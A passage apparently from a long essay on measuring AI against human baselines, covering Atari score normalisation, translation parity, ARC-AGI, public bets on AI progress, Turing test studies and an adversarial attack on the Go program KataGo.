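Whether it had overtaken people is another matter. The interval allows for luck in the choice of images but not for differences between people, and with one person there is no way to estimate those. The second annotator's interval runs from roughly 8% to 16%, so the two really did differ. A third might have matched either of them, or beaten both. (AI Impacts' five untrained volunteers got between 11% and 26% wrong.)

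The organisers did make one sounder comparison, by testing GoogLeNet, a leading program from 2014, on the same 1,500 images as the annotator. It got 6.8% wrong, compared with 6.7% on all 100,000 test images, so the annotator's images were about as hard as the full set, at least for that program. Testing ResNet the same way requires only those 1,500 images and no more human annotators.

### Translators, and who judges them

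Some tests use people as judges as well as competitors, so the results also depend on how those people judge. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores bilingual judges gave to the system's translations and to those of professional translators. The judges were crowdworkers who saw one sentence at a time.

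Two groups retested the claim later that year. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translations. When judging how faithfully each version rendered the Chinese, the translators had no significant preference for the human one if they saw single sentences, but they preferred it if they saw whole articles. They found the human version more fluent in both cases. Seeing the whole article can matter because some mistakes are invisible in a single sentence. For example, a program can translate a company's name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the third.

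Antonio Toral and colleagues found a different problem. About half of the Chinese texts in the test had been translated from English for the contest. Such texts tend to be simpler and easier to translate back into English. When Toral and colleagues kept only the texts originally written in Chinese, the judges rated the human translations higher. Professional translators also saw a bigger gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

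Microsoft's claim was true by its own definition of parity, as far as anyone has shown, but that definition makes parity easier to claim when the test is weak. A test may fail to find a difference because it had too few judges, or judges who couldn't see the difference. It would have been safer to state in advance how big a gap still counts as parity, and then show that the real gap is smaller. The system dates from 2018, so this is little evidence of how well today's models translate.

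### Two hundred per cent, or twenty

Points in one video game mean nothing in another, so researchers who try a program on dozens of games need a common scale. For DQN, a program that learned to play old Atari games, DeepMind's researchers used what people now call the human-normalized score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

(system − random) / (human − random) × 100%

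Random button-pressing gets 0%, and a professional games tester gets 100%.

Suppose random play in some game earns 100 points, the tester earns 1,100 and the world record holder earns 10,100. A system that earns 2,100 points beats random play by 2,000. That is 200% of the tester's 1,000-point margin over random play, but 20% of the record holder's 10,000-point margin. A headline could truthfully describe the system as either twice as good as a human or a fifth as good.

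Real games give similar figures. In Alien, random play scores about 228 points and the tester scored 7,128. One agent listed in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) scored 48,735, which is 703% measured against the tester and 19% measured against the record.

The 100% mark stands for a person who has had two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the tester wasn't a champion, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde looked up the world records for *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) and found them for 58 of their 61 games. The median record was about 4,400% on the tester's scale. People had been calling programs superhuman for results like those of Rainbow, then one of the best, which had a median of about 200%.

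Toromanoff and colleagues then built a stronger program, Rainbow-IQN, and scored it on a scale where the human record was 100%. Its median score was 3.1%. Researchers usually stopped a program after 5 or 30 minutes, but record holders had played for hours, so the team also tested Rainbow-IQN without a time limit. It beat the record in none of the 58 games within 5 minutes, in one within 30 minutes, and in only four with unlimited time. In Bowling, it learned to knock the pins down one at a time because its training treated a big reward as worth no more than a small one.

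Later programs did far better on both scales. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first program to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual set. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, reported an average of 10,078% on the tester's scale, about a hundred times the tester's level. Their program beat the world record in 24 games, fewer than half of the set. A few games in which the tester did badly can push this average very high. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, the world records themselves average about 123,000% on the same scale.

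Researchers still use the tester's scores as a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls this baseline "expert", where Toromanoff and colleagues had called it a beginner's, and takes scores above 100% to suggest superhuman ability. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the scores only as fixed reference points. Keeping them for that purpose makes sense because programs from 2015 and 2026 can then go on the same chart, but it doesn't justify calling any program superhuman. If "superhuman" means better than the best human measured, a program has to beat the record holders, whose scores are far above 100% on the tester's scale in most games.

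### The best of how many people?

The standard "better than the best human measured" gets harder to meet as more people are measured, because the best of a hundred people is usually better than the best of ten. Suppose a system beats 97.7% of people (two standard deviations above the average, if scores follow a bell curve). The chance that it beats all of ten people picked at random is 0.977¹⁰, or 0.79. For a hundred people, the chance is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 0.10, and for about thirty it is even. The choice of sample size can therefore favor a company that wants to call its system superhuman or a critic who wants to prevent that.

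A system that beats all of ten randomly chosen people is probably quite good, but we can be 95% confident only that it is above the 74th percentile. If it beats all of a hundred, this rises to the 97th percentile, and it takes about three hundred to reach the 99th. CheXNet did better than three of four radiologists. Even if those four were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a program that beats only a fifth of radiologists or one that beats nearly all of them.

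Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by using percentiles. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A single unusual score can set the maximum but barely affects the median. They also note that the system's own score is uncertain, because the tasks may be poor or may not isolate the ability they are meant to test, and because the same model can give very different answers when asked the same question again.

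A world record is the highest score anyone has submitted, and presumably far more people have tried to set one in Ms. Pac-Man than in Krull. Some of the 24 records may therefore have been much harder to beat than others.

Pooling people's results question by question gives a different kind of maximum. In the study of ARC-AGI-1, 790 of the 800 puzzles (98.8%) were solved by at least one person. No individual scored 98.8% on the full set, or could have, since most tried only five puzzles. The figure is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, but a system measured against it is being compared with the best of about ten people on each puzzle, chosen after their answers were marked.

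Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into the same issue in 2025, when it held a contest to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty specialists and strong students, in eight teams with internet access, worked on 23 problems for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a fairly small model, solved about 22%, which was more than the average team but less than the 35% that the teams solved between them, counting every problem that at least one team got right. With sixteen teams, the combined figure would probably have been higher. Some of the problems might also take a specialist days, in which case such a short contest measures speed more than what mathematicians can do.

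A baseline can also depend on who gets left out. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that ten members of the public try each game. For every level, the researchers rank only the people who completed it, by how few actions they used, and take roughly the middle one as the baseline. If five of the ten completed a level, "human" performance on it is the third-best of ten. This is reasonable for measuring how efficiently people solve a level when they do solve it. But a model that matches the baseline on such a level has done better than the median person who played, and a headline about "average humans" would understate the model's performance.

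### Scales normed to the whole population

A practical drawback of all these baselines is that each applies to only one test. When models get nearly everything right, researchers write a harder test and must then recruit people again or go without a human baseline. Romero and colleagues propose avoiding this by measuring question difficulty on scales defined relative to the whole world population.

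The method starts with questions that many people have already answered, from international school tests, public reasoning tests and a large British health study. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Other language models then estimate what share of the world's people would get it right. These models are given information about who took the test and how well those people did, and have to allow for things like age, schooling and how much people forget after they leave school. The last step converts the estimated share, *p*, into a level with the formula *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*). If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

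If this worked, it would be useful in arguments like Ruth and Sam's. A model that could handle level 2 reasoning questions could do what about 1% of people can, whichever benchmark the questions came from. If somebody then demanded a harder benchmark, everyone could see how much higher a level they were asking for.

Having language models guess how the whole world would perform is the step that requires the most trust. Romero and colleagues tested it on smaller extrapolations by giving the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to predict the results of the full sample. On the reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 7 when assuming that everybody does as well as the subgroup.

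On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, their predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results. The subgroups' own unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so by that measure it would have been better not to adjust them. Romero and colleagues also report that the errors grow with cultural distance. They suggest that better models may close the gap, which is possible. But extrapolating from one subgroup to a sample that includes it is a much smaller step than extrapolating from British volunteers or schoolchildren to all of humanity, and nobody has a world sample to check the larger step against.

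The scales also aren't uniform yet. If ten times fewer people could answer the questions at each step up, the base would be 10 for every ability. The estimated base was about 32 for coping with a large volume of material, about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension, which means that questions rated higher for comprehension were hardly any harder for people. Romero and colleagues take this as a reason to revise the levels and write harder questions. For now, if a model reached level 4 in comprehension, nobody could infer from that how many people can do the same.

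## Writing the standard down before the result

However well researchers measure the humans, people can still decide after the test how high a score they wanted. Ruth and Sam could have avoided most of their quarrel by writing down a standard before the program ran. A complete one contains seven things:

1. The task, in enough detail for a stranger to set it.
2. The comparison class. (A standard can do without one if a right answer is right whoever gives it, as with a calculator.)
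3. The conditions, such as the tools, time and number of attempts that each side gets.
4. The threshold, as a number if possible.
5. The deadline, including whether the test happens on that day or at any time before it.
6. The judge, and somebody to appeal to.
7. What each side will concede if the system meets the standard, and if it doesn't.

People who bet on AI usually specify most of these, because they need to settle who won. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet is worth taking only if they think their chance of winning is above 20%. The bet measures growth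 from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes an offer by Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical about AI, to bet Scott Alexander that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029. DeBoer prefers economic measures because, he complains, undefined terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly". But economic figures are a poor measure of how good AI is at any particular task, since machines could be very good at a job for years before employers used them much.

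### A llama with a bell on its tail

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away with a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human abilities, and offered to bet.

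*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives Alexander's proposed terms. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator they could access and make ten images for each. The prompts described a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

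| When | Image generator | Prompts right | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The best then available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then the company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the three-year bet after three months. Commenters protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, the farmer didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. His own terms had set the test for 1 June 2025, so no picture made in 2022 could have won.

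The terms required accurate details but allowed ten attempts at each prompt, so a generator that drew a prompt correctly only one time in five would still pass that prompt 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This matters less for the final result, because GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Alexander now thinks the judges were right to reject the earlier generators, which had got some pictures right by coincidence.

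He won the bet, but his original forecast of a few months was wrong. Not counting the claim he withdrew, Imagen 3 was the first generator he credited with three correct prompts, about two and a half years after he made the bet.

### Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan, who thinks people overrate at least 95% of new technologies, took this as a sign that they were overrating AI too. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, challenged him to a bet.

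Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each. Caplan grades the answers on the same scale as his students', and Barnett wins $500 if at least five get an A or A-minus. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an earlier one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is off.

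GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan graded its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. It got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had written, an obvious advantage for a program that has read a great deal. If it had done only as well on those as on the other true-or-false questions, it would have scored 63.5, which is still an A.

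Barnett ran the same exam himself and gave GPT-4 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He graded more harshly than Caplan, even though he had bet on a high mark. GPT-4's answers also varied between the two runs. On a question about the return to education, it answered "false" for Caplan's reader and "true" for Barnett, and its mark for that question rose from 4 to 10. With only one attempt at each exam, the result therefore depends quite a lot on luck.

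Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had been trained on the old exam, which he had posted on his blog, so he gave it an exam for a new course. It scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class. "This is the real deal", he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* in April 2023.

Caplan did not concede the bet, since he thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. This was a reasonable estimate. If a model has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it will fall short of the five A's it needs about 11% of the time. But he did concede the argument, writing that his reliance on past technologies had "clearly failed" him and that this software really was an exception. Instead of moving the goalposts by changing the test, he changed his opinion almost six years before he had to.

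### Two hours with each candidate

The most detailed terms are in a 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The total stake of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

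Turing left open how long the questioning should last and who should do it. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gives the rules for his bet with Kapor, which set up a committee of the two men and a third member acceptable to both. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge spends two hours exchanging typed messages with each of the four candidates, then says which are human and ranks them from least to most human. The computer passes if it fools at least two judges and its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

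A perfect imitator could easily fail this trial. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people, it would be equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so it would finish in the top two half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. Each session has at least three such trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee will have to decide.

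The comparison class is a human being as people understood the term in 2001, without genetic enhancement or any help from machine intelligence. This sensibly excludes a competitor who is using a chatbot. But the definition also covers external computers and, read very literally, could disqualify almost anyone who regularly works with AI.

The two men can amend the rules by agreement, but only if a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's purpose. Neither can demand a harder test merely because a computer has come close to passing.

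The bet is still open. In 2014 people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from accepting this, but he posted a transcript and found the program lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test, study finds* reports that recent models have passed as human in conversations of five or 15 minutes, well short of the two hours the bet requires.

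In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) put the chance of a pass at 85%. A play-money market listed with *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* gave 52% for much the same event, a surprisingly large gap for terms this precise.

### The date that moved away

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public. One of its questions asks when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to be able to do four things:

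- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
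- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game.

Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI was once 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market based on the Metaculus question. The forecast later moved to April 2027, then to November 2027, and by 26 July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed 23 August 2028. The forecast date slipped by almost three years even though AI systems improved enormously in the meantime.

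The criteria probably explain most of this change, although a forecast can also move later if systems improve more slowly than people expected. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had reportedly met every criterion except the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires one system to meet all the criteria. The limit on training data is also hard to apply, because a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check.

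That leaves the game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on it and the other Atari games, but it needed far more than 100 hours of practice and couldn't take an exam. A current language model might do better, given how quickly such models improved at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in 2026. But someone has to run the test and announce the result, and companies have little reason to spend money on a game from 1984.

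If forecasters think there is the same small chance each month that somebody will do this, their median date will move a month later for every month in which nothing happens. Nobody seems to have asked the forecasters for their reasons, so this explanation is partly a guess. One check would be to see whether forecasts under other definitions of AGI moved later over the same period.

People also misjudged which criterion would cause the delay. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. The trader who bet against 2025, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system, understood the detailed criteria better.

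### How terms go wrong

A developer could meet the Metaculus criteria in a way nobody had in mind, without making a system any more general. It could train an existing language model further on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the one Atari game. The result would be a single system that could talk about its answers, but the extra training might make it worse at everything else.

Loopholes also hurt people whose predictions were right. *Mantic Monday* explains a rude name that prediction market users have for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses on a technicality. Writing the purpose beside the terms, as Kurzweil and Kapor did, partly fixes this, but it gives the judge more to interpret.

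A test can also stop being used. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, so a judge now has to imagine what would have won its silver medal. A similar problem could have affected another bet, in which Barnett and a colleague backed slower progress. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, one of them expected to lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the chosen benchmarks. He also admitted that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. It is safer to name a replacement test in advance, or to agree to cancel the bet if nobody can run the original.

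Judges have discretion even when the terms are carefully written. Gwern accepted GPT-4o's basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave one generator credit for four prompts, while Alexander, looking at a different set of its pictures, gave it credit for three. Caplan deducted five of 15 points from GPT-4's answer on a universal basic income, partly because it had missed that the point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that they were wrong. An economist who supported the policy might have marked the answer differently.

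Caplan also wrote the exams and stood to lose $500. He seems to have been scrupulous, and in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* he points out that the terms of another bet make him "the judge in my own case". But it's better to choose a judge with nothing at stake and, where possible, hide which answers came from the machine. Even an impartial judge needs a threshold. An expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Scientific American asks how the panel will decide.

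Bettors most often leave out the seventh element. Vitor had said that image generators failed because they lacked "an actual internal world model". Alexander thinks that understanding is just matching deeper patterns, and he took his win as support for this. But the terms covered only five prompts and $100, so Vitor could pay and still say that GPT-4o had no such model without breaking any promise. Alexander even gave him evidence for this by reporting that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt, which combined the fox, the raven, the basketball and a newspaper headline.

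Kurzweil's rules are better, because under them a computer the judges can't reliably unmask is "considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence". Kapor describes the test more modestly, as whether a computer can impersonate a human, so even he and Kurzweil may disagree about what a pass would show.

### Ruth and Sam write it down

Sam's remaining objection is that the program wins because it has an accurate map. Ruth thinks it would also do well in an unfamiliar city with an outdated map. They could write this down as follows.

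| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Direct a car from the central station to 50 addresses, drawn at random from the post office's list, in a city that has rebuilt some of its roads in the past two years |
| Comparison class | 25 taxi drivers with at least five years' experience who have never worked in that city, drawn at random from those who apply. Each does ten addresses, so every address gets five drivers |
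| Conditions | The program and the taxi drivers give directions to hired drivers, who follow them. Everyone has the same two-year-old map and no internet. All six cars for an address leave together, once. The company may not collect data on the city beforehand. The taxi drivers get a day's pay and a bonus for each early arrival |
| Threshold | The program wins an address if it arrives before the middle one of the five taxi drivers. It must win at least 35 of the 50 |
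| Deadline | The test starts on 5 June 2028, with the version on sale on 1 March. If nobody has held it by the end of 2028, neither side may claim anything |
| Judge | A retired driving examiner whom neither of them knows. She picks the city and sees the arrival times without being told which car the program directed. Ruth and Sam can change the rules only before the first journey, and only if both agree |
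| Concessions | At 35 or more, Sam will say that the program finds addresses in a strange city, with an old map, better than a typical working taxi driver does. At 15 or fewer, Ruth will say that it does this worse. At anything in between, both will say that the test didn't settle it |

A program as good as these drivers would beat the middle driver on about half the addresses. It would win 35 or more addresses by luck in about one test in 300, and 15 or fewer just as rarely. Ruth's claim is only about finding addresses, so Sam has not agreed to call the program intelligent if it wins.

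## Judging a change of standard after the result

Suppose Ruth and Sam hold their test, and the program wins 41 of the 50 addresses. Sam says what he promised to say. Then he finds that nearly all the roads the city had rebuilt are on an industrial estate, where none of the 50 addresses was. For every journey in the test, the two-year-old map was as good as a new one. He asks for a second test in a city where the old map is wrong about streets the cars will need.

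Ruth could accuse Sam of moving the goalposts, since he is asking for more after the program won. But they both wanted to know how it copes with an outdated map, and it could have won all 41 addresses without that ability. If a system can pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to show, the test has to change, and people often notice the fault only afterwards. Sam also kept his promise. If he had refused to concede anything until the second test was over, Ruth would have had a better case.

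People who change a standard after seeing the result tend to say that the test didn't really show the AI was good at the task, whether they have a good reason for the change or only an excuse.

### Epicycles and Neptune

The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* compares honest changes of standard to false summits, which look like the top of the mountain until you reach them. It uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to separate these changes from excuses.

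Astronomers who believed that everything circles the Earth had to explain why the planets didn't move as expected. As the essay tells the story, they kept adding epicycles, small circles on top of the large ones, which fitted the existing observations but predicted nothing new. Later astronomers had a similar problem when Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory. They proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and discoveries, and degenerating if they only make it fit the evidence against it.

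A good revision to a standard for AI provides a new way of measuring something and a prediction about how systems will do, rather than only explaining why the latest success doesn't count.

The essay also gives an example of a machine revealing a criterion that nobody had stated. In a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots, a student who had made friends purely by exchanging text online realised that they had all assumed they would meet if one of them travelled near another, and that it would hurt if the visitor didn't get in touch. It would be unfair to accuse the student of inventing this condition to exclude chatbots, because it had been part of those friendships all along.

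Lakatos's distinction is harder to use than the story of Neptune suggests. Mercury also strayed from its expected path, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look for Neptune, proposed in 1859 that another unknown planet was responsible. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Le Verrier made a new and checkable prediction both times. The distinction is therefore a better guide to whether somebody is risking being proved wrong than to whether they are right. It can also take years to apply, and Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme may recover.

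Some honest revisions also come without a new test. Hofstadter built no benchmark and made no new prediction when he withdrew his claim about chess. The opposite case is more worrying, because someone determined never to call a machine intelligent could publish a new test every year, made up of whatever current systems get wrong. Each test would come with a prediction, but no result would change that person's conclusion.

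### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The essay's main example of progressive revision is the ARC-AGI series. Its makers have replaced the benchmark twice, each time after AI systems had become much better at the old version.

| Version | What it is for | Scores around launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Learning a new rule from a few examples | About 5% | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
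| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Interpreting symbols, combining rules and working out how to apply them | 0% for language models without a reasoning mode | 24% for the best entry in the 2025 competition. The leading commercial models came close to human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring an unfamiliar game, modelling it, setting goals and planning | Below 1% | With the standard harness, 62.7% in September 2026 and 81.2% in December. With a company's own settings, 99.9% and then 100% |

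The competition score is from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, who received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams.

It is a good sign that the foundation behind the series didn't take back credit for earlier successes. When it launched the second version, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that systems like o3 had gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. It criticized them as very inefficient and still needing a lot of human supervision to adapt to new domains, but it didn't say that the first benchmark was worthless. The third version also guards against an obvious excuse for failure, because its games leave out language and trivia and rely only on basic ideas such as causality and object permanence, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*.

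*Summits and Goalposts* compares each ARC-AGI release to writing down in advance where the planet should be. This gives too much credit to the low launch scores, because the designers look for tasks that people find easy and current models do badly on. A new version is almost certain to start near zero, whatever intelligence is. The designers also predict that ordinary people will find the tasks easy, and that a model which learns to do them will be better at other unfamiliar tasks. Those predictions are more likely to fail, and the evidence on both is mixed. The essay describes people as nearly perfect on the first version, but crowdworkers averaged 64% on the harder of its two public sets. Opus 5 did much better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI-3 but improved much less on a private set of similar games.

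The series does have a possible end. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This condition is strict and slightly awkward, since people might fail to think of such a task only because they lack imagination. But he stated it before the second and third versions came out, so a fourth version wouldn't move the goalposts he set.

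GPT-6 Astra has complicated the foundation's position. In a statement that OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt of the foundation said Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". His colleague Mike Knoop wrote that they still lacked evidence to call it AGI, as TNW reported. Yet ARC Prize's own definition of AGI requires human learning efficiency, which is roughly what Astra showed in these games.

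Kamradt and Knoop can both be right. The formal version of the definition refers to a range of tasks, and a single set of games is a narrow range. It also takes account of what a system already knew and had practised. But the foundation would have a stronger case if it stated now which other kinds of task a system must learn efficiently. If it builds the next version of its test by collecting tasks that Astra fails, we will learn very little from another launch score near zero.

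### Passing for human in five minutes

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young person who spends a lot of time online, the judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro calls this the first robust demonstration that any artificial system meets Turing's original criterion.

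Gilestro writes that critics responded by largely abandoning the Turing test. Some probably did, but he names nobody who accepted the test before the result and rejected it afterwards, so he may be combining the views of different people. The best-known objections, which he discusses, are much older than the result. John Searle published his in 1980, and in 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that found every reply in a gigantic table. Philosophers who agreed with Searle or Block then can repeat the objection now without changing their standard.

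A critic who did change their mind in 2025 could point to the study's other results. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time when it wasn't told whom to play. Its knowledge was the same either way, so much of its success depended on its manner. The judges also picked ELIZA, a program that swaps pronouns using a method from 1966, over a real person 23% of the time. If such a simple program can fool judges that often, a five-minute conversation with an ordinary judge is a weak test of intelligence.

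That is a good reason to ask for longer conversations and more experienced judges. It also leads to the prediction that such judges will recognize as a machine a system that fooled the others, and the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor already has rules for checking this. Someone who says only that the model is "just good at conversation" has predicted nothing. Everyone should also concede Turing's more modest forecast from 1950, that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He expected this by about the year 2000, a quarter of a century too early.

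### The ring of stones

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Go programs kept improving, and hardly anyone doubted that the best were superhuman. Then Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. In results published in 2023, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

Their program didn't play Go well. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of its groups, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo seemed to rate the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People could learn the trick, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play.

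KataGo's defeats don't invalidate AlphaGo's victory over Lee. AlphaGo won under the agreed rules, and KataGo is a different program, which would still beat any human who played normally. But the defeats do undermine the inference that a program which beats champions must understand everything about the game that they understand. KataGo lost because it missed a danger to a ring of stones that a decent club player can see.

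By Lakatos's standard, this is a very good revision. The researchers found a flaw that anybody can reproduce, their attack also worked against other strong programs, and KataGo remained vulnerable even after its developers trained it against such attacks. One objection is that the test is unfair, since nobody can practise for millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and champions may have blind spots too. But a champion who lost to the ring once would look out for it in the next game, whereas KataGo kept losing to it because it doesn't learn between games.

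A system's average win rate is misleading if opponents can steer the game into the situations where it loses, even if it wins 95% of ordinary games and a person wins only 90%. In the LessWrong discussion *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, one commenter therefore proposes reporting two ranks: that of the highest-ranked person the system beats more than 40% of the time, and that of the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. He admits that the percentages are fairly arbitrary. For KataGo in 2023, the first person would presumably have been the world's best player, and the second would have been no better than a strong amateur. For a good chess program, nobody would qualify as the second person. Reporting both ranks would let people call a system superhuman in ordinary play without hiding its weakness.

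### Who redefined AGI?

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AI has already reached general intelligence. They began from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think we should judge machines by behaviour and conversation, as we judge each other, because we decide that other people understand without looking inside their heads.

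Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's summary for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because very few people reach it either.

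A short reply soon appeared in *Nature*. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims that AGI has arrived depend on redefining the term. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that recent writers have replaced this with high scores on benchmarks, which companies can train for, or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They see no evidence that any system has met the original standard.

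They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007:

ϒ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

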